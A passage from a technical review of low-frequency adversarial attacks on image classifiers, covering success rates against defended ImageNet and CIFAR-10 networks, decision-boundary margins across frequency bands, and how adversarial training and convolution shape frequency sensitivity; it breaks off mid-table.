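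### Results on the defended networks

The low mask gave higher success rates than the middle, high and random masks in every setting, so reducing the number of dimensions can't be what makes the attack effective. The table compares the low mask at n = 128 with the unrestricted attack, using only perturbations from the adversarially trained network without a preprocessor.

| Attack | No preprocessor | D1, denoiser | D2, resizing and padding | D3, geometric changes | D4, median smoothing |
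|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 1 step, unrestricted | 11% | 7.8% | 6.9% | 8.6% | 29% |
| Untargeted, 1 step, low mask | 43% | 44% | 29% | 30% | 38% |
| Untargeted, 10 steps, unrestricted | 96% | 33% | 38% | 41% | 46% |
| Untargeted, 10 steps, low mask | 94% | 94% | 77% | 75% | 91% |
| Targeted, 10 steps, unrestricted | 42% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Targeted, 10 steps, low mask | 56% | 56% | 6.1% | 4.7% | 33% |

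In the first column, the low-frequency step fooled the network four times as often as the unrestricted step. This is surprising because, if the loss were linear over a distance of 16/255, no perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit could raise it more than the unrestricted step, which moves every value by the full ε in the gradient's direction. The low-frequency step is also shorter in ℓ2 norm, since the final masking removes part of it. The loss must therefore bend sharply along the unrestricted step and less sharply along the low-frequency one.

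An unrestricted ten-step attack fooled the network on 96 per cent of images, so nearly every image had a decision boundary within the perturbation limit. Training on one-step perturbations had mostly made that boundary harder to find from the gradient at the original image. The low-frequency attack did better because it needed fewer steps to find the boundary. Sharma and colleagues call such perturbations more "iteration efficient", and note that restricting the frequencies limits the attack only once the unrestricted search has enough steps to succeed consistently.

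They also conclude that the preprocessors give no protection against low-frequency perturbations. Attack success was 94 per cent with and without the denoiser, and median smoothing barely changed it. But random resizing and padding, which move the image, lowered the success of the ten-step attack from 94 to 77 per cent and that of the targeted attack from 56 to 6.1 per cent. At n = 128 the mask still contains waves with a period of less than five pixels, and a shift of two or three pixels nearly reverses such a wave. Attacks with smaller values of n should lose less success to these transformations.

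### Transfer and the cleanly trained network

Restricting the attack to low frequencies did not help against the undefended NASNet. A single low-frequency step at n = 128 fooled it on 42 per cent of images, compared with 49 per cent for an unrestricted step. With ten steps, both attacks reached 98 per cent, or 64 per cent when targeted. The restricted attack worked about as well on the defended network as on the undefended one, at 43 and 42 per cent for one step, so the two networks differ almost entirely in how well the unrestricted attack works on them.

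For the transfer tests, Sharma and colleagues computed perturbations on one or three cleanly trained networks and on one or three adversarially trained ones. The published version gives the success rates for every pair of source and target. The table shows the untargeted ten-step attack. It lists the unrestricted rate first, then the rate for the low mask at n = 128. The last column averages the four defences.

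| Source networks | NASNet, undefended | Adversarially trained network | With preprocessor, D1 to D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, cleanly trained | 30% → 27% | 9% → 18% | 10% → 18% |
| Three, cleanly trained | 70% → 65% | 18% → 46% | 21% → 45% |
| One, adversarially trained | 7.9% → 39% | 7.8% → 37% | 7% → 36% |
| Three, adversarially trained | 19% → 62% | 13% → 60% | 13% → 57% |

The low-frequency mask made transfer between cleanly trained networks slightly worse. Against defended targets, it raised the success rate for all twenty source-target pairs, from 13 to 39 per cent on average. The gains were smallest when the source was a single cleanly trained network. The preprocessors added almost no protection here, including the two that move the image. With three adversarially trained sources, 60 per cent of low-frequency perturbations fooled the network without a preprocessor, and 54 to 60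 per cent fooled the versions with one.

The first column also limits the conclusion about undefended networks. When the perturbation came from adversarially trained networks, restricting it to low frequencies raised success on NASNet from 19 to 62 per cent, so a cleanly trained target is just as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as a defended one. The low-frequency mask fails to help only when the source is also cleanly trained, probably because cleanly trained networks share weaknesses at higher frequencies too, and the mask removes those frequencies. Sharma and colleagues offer the same explanation.

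Defended networks are sometimes less vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations than undefended ones. Perturbations made with three cleanly trained source models fooled the undefended NASNet on 65 per cent of images and the defended networks on about 45 per cent. The two rates were nearly equal only when the source models were adversarially trained.

Targeted transfer failed almost completely. Averaged over the twenty pairs of source and defended target, the unrestricted attack succeeded 0.02 per cent of the time and the low-frequency attack 1.6 per cent. The best result against a defended target was 5.4 per cent.

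### Why query-based attacks gain on undefended networks

These results seem to conflict with those of Guo and colleagues, whose low-frequency boundary attack needed about a quarter of the queries on an undefended ResNet-50. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* describes a wider contradiction between studies that find networks more vulnerable at high frequencies and attacks that succeed at low ones. Differences in how each attacker learns the gradient explain much of the apparent conflict between Guo and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues.

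A white-box attacker gets the whole gradient g from one backward pass, whatever the number of dimensions. To first order, a perturbation of length ρ can raise the loss by ρ‖g‖ in the full space and by ρ‖P_S g‖ in the subspace, so the restriction weakens the attack without saving any computation. At r = 1/8, the subspace captures between 14 and 40 per cent of the squared gradient norm, which leaves the attacker between 37 and 63 per cent of the possible increase in loss.

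A query-based attacker has to estimate the gradient by probing the loss one query at a time. With 500 probes, the same restriction on the same network makes this attacker's step three to five times as effective, for the same two captured shares.

The defended networks fall between these cases. The attacker has a gradient, but it comes from another network or changes quickly along the step, so only part of it is reliable. The results suggest that the reliable part is mostly low-frequency in these networks. When attacks transfer between cleanly trained networks, the higher frequencies seem to be about as reliable as the low ones, which would explain why discarding them didn't help.

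### The CIFAR-10 result

Sharma and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, using the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. They ran an untargeted attack on 1,000 images, with ten steps and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. For the transfer columns, they generated the attacks on separately trained networks with the same architecture.

| Frequencies kept per axis | Dimensions | White-box | Transfer, adversarially trained source | Transfer, cleanly trained source |
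|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (all) | 3,072 | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24 | 1,728 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 | 768 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 | 192 | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 48 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

On CIFAR-10, restricting perturbations to low frequencies only weakens the attack. Sharma and colleagues take this to mean that CIFAR-10 images have too few dimensions to contain a wide range of frequencies, and that low-frequency perturbations are a problem for robustness only in large natural images.

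The two tests differ in training as well as image size. The CIFAR-10 network was trained against a multi-step attack and the ImageNet network against a one-step attack. The ten-step unrestricted attack succeeded on 96 per cent of images against the ImageNet network and 54.6 per cent against the CIFAR-10 network, although ImageNet's looser limit and larger number of classes account for some of that gap. A strong search during training should find low-frequency perturbations whenever they do the most damage, so a network trained against such a search is less likely to be especially vulnerable to them. The experiment doesn't show whether the smaller images or the better training removed the low-frequency advantage.

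The figures also don't show that low frequencies are unimportant on CIFAR-10. The transfer rates from a cleanly trained source are barely above 12.9 per cent, the network's error rate without any attack, so the success rates probably include images it already got wrong. After subtracting these errors, the unrestricted attack adds 41.7 points of error and the attack on 48 dimensions adds 13.6. The restricted attack therefore does about a third of the damage using 1.6 per cent of the dimensions. If the boundary is roughly flat, an attack on a random subspace of that size would be equivalent to an unrestricted attack with a perturbation an eighth as long, and would probably add only a few points of error.

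### Visibility at equal ℓ∞ size

In the ImageNet examples that Sharma and colleagues show, unrestricted perturbations were imperceptible, but low-frequency ones with the same limit of 16/255 were visible whenever n was 128 or less. The low-frequency perturbations look like blotches of colour over the photograph, though viewers would still recognise the content, such as a standing woman in one example. These judgements rest on a few printed pictures, since the study did not test viewers.

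A simple calculation shows why the ℓ∞ norm does not capture this difference. If every pixel changes independently by 16 steps up or down, the changes mostly cancel when averaged over an 8 × 8 patch, leaving about 2 steps. A wave along one axis with a period of 19 pixels, the fastest allowed at n = 32, keeps about three-quarters of its amplitude in the same average. From a normal viewing distance, the eye blends neighbouring pixels in a similar way, so it smooths out much of the speckle and little of the tint. The ℓ2 norm does not capture the difference either. A change of 16 steps in every value also corresponds to an MSE of 0.0039, almost four times the limit Guo and colleagues set for their attacks.

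The low mask may therefore succeed more often partly because it makes a bigger change to what people see. The competition defences still failed, because they promised robustness within an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, which covers every perturbation within that limit, visible or not. But the success rates don't show that a low-frequency attacker is more dangerous to a service whose pictures people also look at. To test that, an experimenter would have to adjust ε separately for each mask until viewers noticed the changes equally often, and then compare success rates.

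Later attacks have moved towards perceptual limits. Kassis and colleagues' low-frequency attack on diffusion purifiers nearly always succeeded within a small LPIPS distance, so smooth perturbations can work under a limit meant to reflect perception. But LPIPS only approximates human judgement, and their comparison attack used a different kind of limit, so the result doesn't show how large the low-frequency advantage is at equal visibility.

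### Networks trained against multi-step attacks

Later studies have looked at where the remaining weakness lies in networks that trained against multi-step attacks, mostly on small images. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 in this way and attacked it with a 20-step method at ε = 8/255. The perturbations were mostly low-frequency. They then removed all but the central 16 × 16 Fourier coefficients from the attacked images, a quarter of the total:

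| Test images | All frequencies | Lowest quarter only |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.67% | 74.18% |
| 20-step projected gradient attack | 43.12% | 46.12% |
| 20-step Carlini–Wagner attack | 39.78% | 63.83% |

The gradient attack lowered accuracy by 33.6 points on unfiltered images and by 28.1 points on filtered ones. The lowest quarter of the frequencies therefore accounts for about 84 per cent of the drop in accuracy. The Carlini–Wagner attack lost most of its effect after filtering. Its perturbations may end just across the decision boundary, where removing a small part of them can restore the label.

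Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, gradually added back the frequencies of attacked images, starting with the lowest. On cleanly trained convolutional networks, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent, then fell to zero as higher frequencies were added. On adversarially trained ones, accuracy levelled off without the sharp fall, and it was already lower on attacked images than on clean ones at low and middle frequencies. This agrees with the filtering result on ResNet-20. After multi-step adversarial training, more of the remaining vulnerability lies at low frequencies.

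Chen, Yang and colleagues find that clean and attacked images differ mainly at middle and high frequencies, even for adversarially trained networks. Huang, Tao and colleagues describe the perturbations differently, but both descriptions can be correct. Chen, Yang and colleagues plot the ratio of the two images' amplitudes, while Huang, Tao and colleagues plot the difference. Photographs have little amplitude at high frequencies, so a small change there produces a large ratio.

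Evidence on larger images is thinner. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares the spectra of 20-step ImageNet perturbations, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, for an ordinary vision transformer, an adversarially trained one, and a simple classifier that reads a diffusion model's internal features. The ordinary transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, but it had the strongest middle-frequency content of the three. Adversarial training thus seems to reduce the middle frequencies on ImageNet too. The paper rescales each spectrum to a maximum of 1, so the plots compare shapes and not strengths. They show where an unrestricted attack puts its changes, not how often a low-frequency attack succeeds. Attacking the adversarially trained transformer with the four masks would test directly whether the weakness of the 2017 defences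 persists in current robust models.

### Training against low-frequency perturbations

Sharma and colleagues left open why their defended networks were weak at low frequencies. Robustness to low-frequency perturbations may be hard to learn, or the training may have contained few of them. A rough calculation makes the second explanation plausible. If a one-step perturbation with ε = 16/255 were a random pattern of signs, only 1.1 per cent of its squared length would lie in the low-frequency subspace at n = 32. The low-frequency changes in training would then be about 1.7 steps on the 255-step scale, while an attacker confined to that subspace can make changes of about 13.

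Maiya and colleagues divided the frequencies into four equal bands, trained a separate network on adversarial perturbations from each band, and attacked every network with perturbations from each band. Networks resisted attacks from the band they had trained on. Those trained on low-frequency perturbations were robust to low-frequency attacks on every dataset tested, so networks can learn this robustness. A 2019 study had concluded the opposite, but Maiya and colleagues point out that its networks weren't trained on adversarial perturbations.

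Robustness within one frequency band is a limited defence, because an attacker can use another. Some training methods still concentrate on high frequencies. In *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022) describe adversarial examples as a high-frequency phenomenon and add a wavelet-based pooling layer to adversarial training, which lowers the network's error on high-frequency noise. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Maiya and colleagues found that gradients on CIFAR-10 are strongest at high frequencies, so this focus suits that dataset, but it may not suit ImageNet.

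Sharma and colleagues also suggested an approach that takes less computation than adversarial training. If only imperceptible perturbations matter, and low-frequency ones are visible, a network that relied on low frequencies might be robust without adversarial training. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) tested this idea with a training loss that constrains which frequencies a network relies on. On CIFAR-10 and Small ImageNet, accuracy under attack was zero whether the constraint favoured low or high frequencies. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the low-frequency constraint gave some robustness, depending on its strength. When the CIFAR-10 images were low-pass filtered, a few models kept up to 11 per cent accuracy under attack.

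## What the success rates say about where decision boundaries lie

On their own, the success rates of low-frequency attacks are only weak evidence about where decision boundaries lie. The attacks need few queries, which suggests that the margin is short at low frequencies and that the boundary normal leans towards them. This lean would come either from the training data, whose labels may depend mostly on low frequencies, or from the network, whose convolutions and training method may favour some frequencies whatever the data contain. Several experiments have measured the margins directly.

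### From few queries to a short margin

A successful attack shows that the margin, the distance from the input to the decision boundary, is at most the size of the perturbation. It doesn't show that the boundary is closer at low frequencies than elsewhere. Every low-frequency perturbation also belongs to the full space, so the full-space margin can't be larger than the low-frequency one. When a full-space attack needs several times as many queries, it is because the search is harder.

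A failed attack does not give a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. The ordinary boundary attack failed against JPEG compression, even though it could search every direction in which the low-frequency version made progress.

If two attacks differ only in their subspace, their query counts give some information about the boundary's geometry. On a flat boundary, the number of label queries needed for a rough estimate of the normal grows in proportion to m / ‖P_S n‖². If an attack needs fewer queries in S than in the full space, that suggests S captures more of the normal than its share of the dimensions, m/d. Few comparisons change only the subspace. Guo and colleagues' low-frequency boundary attack also used a different step rule, which halved its queries per step. Shukla and colleagues compared cosine waves with an equal number of random directions on one network, which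 is better evidence that the subspace captures a disproportionate share of the normal.

A white-box attack does not need to estimate the gradient. Its errors should be similar in subspaces of equal size, so comparing perturbation lengths is fairer than comparing query counts.

### From a short margin to the direction of the normal

If the boundary is flat, D / D_S equals ‖P_S n‖, and measuring the margin in one frequency band after another gives the spectrum of the normal. This assumption has a consequence that an experimenter can test. If the bands S_1 to S_k are orthogonal and together fill the space, their captured shares add up to 1, and therefore

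1/D_1² + … + 1/D_k² = 1/D².

If the left side is larger, the boundary is close to the image in more directions than a single flat boundary would be, because it curves or because other classes lie nearby. If the left side is smaller, the boundary bends away, or the attack overshot in some of the bands.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, calibrated this kind of measurement on artificial data. They generated 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. The label determined a point's position along one direction, and the other 99 directions contained only Gaussian noise. They rotated the data at random so that the informative direction would not line up with a coordinate axis, then trained a deep fully connected network and a logistic regression, a linear classifier. The table gives the median margins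 for 1,000 points.

| Directions searched | Deep network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The informative direction | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.36 | 38.3 |
| 3 random directions | 27.90 | 12.08 |
| 3 random directions within the noise | 102.0 | 192.98 |

Perturbations restricted to the noise directions can fool both classifiers, although these directions carry no information about the label. By the projection formula, they account for about 0.4 per cent of the boundary normal's squared length for the logistic regression and 4 per cent for the deep network. Some of this comes from training on finite data. For a linear classifier trained with a single gradient step, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues prove that the squared ratio of the informative margin to the margin in S noise directions is typically about σ²S / (Nε²), where σ is the size of the noise, ε the size of the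 feature and N the number of training points. The ratio shrinks with more data but never reaches zero. The deep network's larger figure may reflect a curved boundary instead of a real tilt of the normal toward the noise directions.

A margin that is much shorter in one frequency band than in other bands of the same size is some evidence that the network has learned a feature there, but a finite margin alone is not.

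### Margins in successive frequency bands

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimated how far images lie from the decision boundary in different frequency bands. They took square blocks of DCT coefficients along the diagonal of the coefficient matrix, from the lowest frequencies in the top-left corner to the highest in the bottom-right. For each test image, they used a version of DeepFool confined to one block to search for the shortest perturbation that changed the label. They preferred DeepFool to attacks with a fixed size limit, which don't measure distance, and to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which they found harder to tune and much slower.

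On ImageNet, each block covers 16 × 16 frequencies, or 768 dimensions if the three colour channels vary separately. The lowest block is the low-frequency subspace at r = 1/14. The margin in a random subspace of the same size would be about 14 times the full-space margin.

All three ImageNet networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) had small margins in the lowest-frequency blocks and large ones in the highest. Networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, the margins were much more even across the spectrum. Within each dataset, networks of different designs gave similar curves. Blocks away from the diagonal followed the same trend.

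To test whether the choice of basis had produced this pattern by accident, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced the DCT waves with a random orthonormal basis on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the differences between blocks disappeared. The random-subspace theorem predicts this, because every random block captures nearly the same share of the normal. The differences on MNIST therefore depend on frequency, not on the number of dimensions. The control didn't include ImageNet.

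These measurements are much better evidence than query counts that the boundary's normal leans toward low frequencies, because the blocks have equal size and the attacker sees the exact gradient in each. However, DeepFool may overshoot more in high-frequency blocks, where the gradient is weak and the linear steps are long, which would exaggerate the contrast. The diagonal blocks also cover only a fourteenth of the ImageNet spectrum, so their margins can't be used to test whether the boundary is flat. On CIFAR-10, the paper also reports margins for a full grid of overlapping 8 × 8 blocks, sixteen of which cover the spectrum exactly once. Summing 1/D_j² over those sixteen blocks for each image would test flatness directly.

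Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not require pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, since they wanted to measure distances to the decision boundary, not produce valid images. An attacker who must keep pixels in that range needs a perturbation at least as long.

### Training on images with reversed frequencies

The short margins at low frequencies might come from the photographs or from the network's design. To separate the two, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of each image's DCT coefficients along both axes, swapping the lowest frequency with the highest, and trained new networks on the resulting images. The reversal turns an evenly grey image into a one-pixel checkerboard that fades towards the edges. Because it only reorders the coefficients, it preserves the distances between images and loses no information.

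On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins also reversed, so the new networks had short margins at high frequencies and long ones at low frequencies. Because the architecture and training method were the same, the location of the short margins must depend on the data. The effect was hard to see on CIFAR-10 because the margins were nearly even across frequencies to begin with.

Still, the margins for the reversed images were not an exact mirror image of the originals, and accuracy fell. The table compares networks trained on original and reversed images. Its last two columns give the accuracy under attack of networks that were also adversarially trained.

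| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, original | Clean accuracy, reversed | Attacked accuracy, original | Attacked accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 99.53% | 99.52% | 80.26% | 81.97% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 89.39% | 87.42% | 50.15% | 35.64% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 88.67% | 52.38% | 37.24% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 91.19% | 54.86% | 42.32% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 68.12% | 35.16% | not tested |

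A learner with no preference among directions would do equally well on the original and reversed images. A fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights, trained by plain gradient descent, is close to this. On the reversed CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional networks lost only one or two points of clean accuracy but 12 to 15 points of accuracy under attack. For adversarial training, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the attack's limits along with the images, so an easier attack on the original images can't explain the loss. But they didn't tune the training settings for the reversed data, and they stopped the ImageNet run early to save computation, so part of each gap may be an artefact.

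The data thus largely determine where the short margins lie, while the architecture affects how accurate and robust the network becomes with them.

### Information that a network could use but doesn't

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that networks create boundaries only where the training data contain features that help separate the classes. To test this, they kept only the lowest 16 × 16 DCT coefficients of each CIFAR-10 image, a quarter of the total, and trained a DenseNet-121 on the filtered images. Its margins became very large at high frequencies. In the highest-frequency block, 95 per cent of test images had a margin above 5.05, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 23 steps on the 255-step scale.

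The network trained on filtered images classified 89.67 per cent of the unfiltered test images correctly, only slightly fewer than the 93.03 per cent for a network trained on unfiltered images. The network trained on unfiltered images classified only 27.45 per cent of the filtered images correctly, because removing their high frequencies moved them across decision boundaries that lay along those frequencies.

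Boundaries also disappear when the training data no longer support them. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained the ordinary network for a few more epochs on filtered images, its high-frequency margins grew as well.

Useful information in a frequency band doesn't guarantee a short margin there. On MNIST, a ResNet-18 trained on images without their lowest 14 × 14 coefficients reached 98.71 per cent accuracy on such images, so the high frequencies are enough to tell digits apart. The same architecture trained on ordinary MNIST scored 15.73 per cent on the filtered images, so it hardly used those frequencies. ImageNet also has usable high frequencies. Yin and colleagues reached 50 per cent accuracy with networks trained on heavily high-pass filtered photographs in which people can see almost nothing.

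The data contain several sets of features, and the network uses some of them. In the reversal experiment, the networks changed bands when the images did, so a fixed preference for low frequencies can't be the only explanation. Amplitude is a likely candidate. Photographs have much larger coefficients at low frequencies, and gradient descent tends to learn first from the directions in which the inputs vary most. Reversing the spectrum moves both the large amplitudes and the information to high frequencies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of amplitude from that of information.

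Datasets differ in how much they depend on the lowest frequencies. Maiya and colleagues divided the spectrum into four bands and trained networks while randomly deleting part of one band from the images. Deleting 90 per cent of the lowest band lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest band had little effect on accuracy except on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 only the central 45 × 45 Fourier frequencies of each ImageNet image, about 4 per cent of the total, and it still reached 70.82 per cent accuracy, against 76.23 per cent without the filter. These differences match the margins, since the small margins are concentrated at low frequencies on ImageNet and spread over the whole spectrum on CIFAR-10.

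### Where adversarial training puts its perturbations

In Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' tests, adversarial training increased the margins at all frequencies, and the increase was largest at high frequencies on all three datasets. In the flat model, this means a larger share of the boundary's normal vector lies at low frequencies. That is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' finding that the low-frequency mask helped attacks most against adversarially trained networks.

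One explanation for that weakness was that adversarial training rarely includes low-frequency perturbations, because its search nearly always ends in high-frequency noise. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the spectrum of the perturbations used to train a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, which came from seven-step attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 1. Throughout training, the perturbations' energy lay at low frequencies, with hardly any at high ones. A shortage of low-frequency examples therefore can't explain the weakness for that kind of training.

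The explanation may still hold for the networks that Sharma and colleagues attacked, which were trained on ImageNet with single ℓ∞ steps. An ℓ∞ step uses the sign of the gradient, which moves part of the gradient's energy to higher frequencies, while an ℓ2 step keeps the gradient's spectrum. Measuring the spectrum of single-step perturbations during ImageNet training would settle whether the explanation holds for these networks.

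The finding also casts doubt on an assumption behind the explanation, that a network becomes robust only at the frequencies it trains on. Here the perturbations were low-frequency, but the margins grew most at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reproduced the effect on artificial data whose classes differed by a small offset along one direction and a large alternating pattern along another. When the offset was below 0.2, the network relied on the alternating pattern and ignored the offset. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to separating the classes by the offset alone. It classified the test data perfectly in either case. Moving the training points slightly in one direction can therefore remove a boundary in another.

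The result is compatible with the within-band robustness that Maiya and colleagues found, because a search confined to one band never tests the others, while an unrestricted search would move to high frequencies as soon as the boundary there became the closest. Training against an unrestricted search may therefore keep high-frequency margins long, even if few training perturbations end up at those frequencies.

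Adversarial training on reversed CIFAR-10 images also reversed the margins, and did so more clearly than ordinary training had. The training perturbations were high-frequency throughout.

### One wave against the worst case

Yin and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with short margins at low frequencies. In their single-wave test, ordinary networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, on ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10. The three studies measure different things:

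| Study | Perturbation | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | ImageNet, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues | Shortest label-changing one in a block of DCT waves | Similar margins at all frequencies | Short margins at low frequencies |
| Yin and colleagues | One Fourier wave with random sign, ℓ2 norm 4 (CIFAR-10) or 15.7 (ImageNet) | Errors at all but the lowest frequencies | Errors at all but the lowest frequencies |
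| Maiya and colleagues | Most harmful one at a given frequency, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 (CIFAR-10) or 4/255 (ImageNet) | High frequencies most harmful | Low to middle frequencies matter most |

Much of the conflict on ImageNet comes from differing definitions of "low" frequency. Yin and colleagues show only the central 63 × 63 square of the Fourier spectrum, which contains waves of up to 31 cycles across the image. The low-frequency DCT subspace contains waves of up to 13.5 cycles along each axis at r = 1/8 and 27.5 at r = 1/4. Most of the frequencies at which the network failed therefore lie within, or just outside, the range that attackers search. The network's resistance at the very lowest frequencies agrees with Guo and colleagues' white-box test, in which the attack failed on 44 per cent of images when it could use only the 147 lowest-frequency waves.

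The tests also measure different kinds of robustness. If the normal to the decision boundary spreads evenly over the 768 waves of a block, an attacker who can combine all the waves needs a perturbation only about 1/28 as long as one who can use a single wave.

On a flat boundary at distance 2.05, the average in Guo and colleagues' white-box test, a single-wave perturbation of length 15.7 changes the label only if that wave accounts for at least 1.7 per cent of the normal's squared length. Even if the subspace at r = 1/8 captures 40 per cent of the squared length, the average wave in it accounts for 0.017 per cent, a hundred times too little. If the margin is only 1.2, as the results of *GSBA^K* suggest, the average wave still falls short by a factor of more than thirty. Yet waves of this size lowered accuracy on ImageNet to less than 30 per cent at some frequencies. The damage must come from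 a few unusually important waves or from the way the network responds far from the original picture, where the boundary may curve or other classes may be closer. The single-wave test therefore gives little information about the normal at the nearest boundary point.

On CIFAR-10, the studies broadly agree that the decision boundaries of ordinary networks lie closest in high-frequency directions. Maiya and colleagues found that after adversarial training, low-frequency attacks become the most harmful instead. Yin and colleagues saw a similar change at the very lowest frequencies. Against noise confined to a 3 × 3 square of Fourier frequencies, with an ℓ2 norm of 8, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, Maiya and colleagues found the same trend across frequencies before and after adversarial training.

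When Maiya and colleagues retrained networks on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images, the gradients still lay at lower frequencies than on CIFAR-10. Image size, which Sharma and colleagues gave as the reason for the CIFAR-10 result, therefore doesn't explain the difference between datasets.

A more direct method is to take the Fourier transform of the loss gradient and add up the energy at each frequency. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) did this for 1,000 validation images per dataset in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*. They found that ordinary ImageNet networks are sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, and that the spectrum depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Networks with this wide sensitivity could still be more sensitive to each low-frequency coefficient than to each high-frequency one, because the paper reports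 energy per ring of the spectrum and a ring of radius k contains roughly 2πk coefficients. If the energy were spread evenly over the rings, each low-frequency coefficient would have much more of it. The gradient at the image also differs from the normal at the boundary if the boundary curves. Still, adding up the energy in the rings inside the low-frequency subspace would estimate the share of the normal's energy that lies there, without any attack.

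### Why convolution favours few frequencies

Gradient descent can be biased toward some solutions over others even when all of them fit the training data perfectly. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) works out this bias for networks without nonlinear functions. In its convolutional networks with L layers, the first L − 1 layers are convolutions that wrap around at the edges and have filters as wide as the input, and the last layer is fully connected. Whatever its depth, such a network computes ⟨x, β⟩ for an input x and a single vector β.

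Let β̂ be the Fourier transform of β. Convolution in the pixel domain is multiplication in the Fourier domain, so each coefficient of β̂ is a product of L numbers, one from each layer:

β̂[k] = ŵ_1[k] × ŵ_2[k] × … × ŵ_L[k].

Under the theorem's assumptions, gradient descent tends towards weights with a small total squared length. For a given β̂[k], the sum of the L squares is smallest when all L factors have the same size, |β̂[k]|^(1/L). The smallest possible total is then

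L × Σ_k |β̂[k]|^(2/L).

For a β of a given length, this total is smaller when β is concentrated in a few Fourier coefficients. If a β of length 1 is spread evenly over 100 coefficients instead of concentrated in one, the total is 10 times as large with two layers and 32 times as large with four. Deeper networks are therefore more strongly biased towards using few frequencies. In a fully connected linear network, the total depends only on the length of β, so depth makes no difference and gradient descent finds the β with the largest ordinary ℓ2 margin.

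The theorem covers networks trained with an exponential loss on two-class data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. It assumes that training drives the loss to zero and that the direction of the weights converges. With two layers, gradient descent finds the β with the smallest sum |β̂[1]| + |β̂[2]| + … among those that classify every training point with a set margin. With more layers, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point of the corresponding problem, which may not be the best solution. Gunasekar and colleagues expect narrower filters, several outputs and nonlinear layers to change the preference, but they think a related one will remain.

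*Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) uses the theorem to argue that architecture affects robustness even among linear models. With two layers, a perturbation δ changes the output by at most the product of the sum of the |β̂[k]| and the largest coefficient magnitude in δ̂. Minimising that sum therefore protects the training points best against perturbations spread thinly over many frequencies, and leaves them relatively more vulnerable to perturbations concentrated on the few frequencies the network uses.

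The theorem doesn't predict which frequencies these will be. Its total stays the same if the coefficients are reordered, so a β with ten high frequencies has the same total as one with ten low ones, and only the data determine which occurs. Low-frequency attacks are a weak test of this theory because they measure how much of the normal lies in a fixed set of waves, not how many waves it is spread over. A captured share of 40 per cent at r = 1/8 could lie in 20 waves or be spread over all 2,352. SimBA's modest gain from the DCT suggests an uneven spread, but other explanations also fit. A better test would sort the normal's DCT coefficients by size and count how many are needed to reach half of its squared length.

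### Local filters and high frequencies

Real networks use filters a few pixels wide. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, argue that these narrow filters bias networks towards high frequencies. Their argument rests on the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, by which a filter confined to a few pixels must spread over many frequencies. The principle alone doesn't imply that the filter favours high frequencies, since a filter that averages three neighbouring pixels is narrow but favours low ones. Only experiments can show whether training makes use of the high frequencies.

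The experiments compared the spectra of weights learned by small networks with one or three hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10. For linear networks with one hidden layer, the sum of the coefficients' magnitudes was about 2.9 times their ℓ2 norm with full-width filters, 4.1 times with full connections and 5.2 times with narrow filters. A lower ratio means a more concentrated spectrum, so full-width convolution gave the sparse spectrum described by the theorem, and narrow filters gave the least sparse. The narrow-filter networks also had more energy at high frequencies, and this effect grew as the filters got smaller.

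Ortega Caro and colleagues tested what the networks could learn by hiding a class-dependent signal in one ring of each image's Fourier spectrum, in both the training and test images. The signal at high frequencies was a thousandth as strong as at low frequencies. The table gives test accuracies for linear networks with three hidden layers, which classify roughly 40 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

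| Network | Signal at low frequencies | Signal at middle frequencies | Signal at high frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filters, shared across the image | 100% | 94.17% | 98.47% |
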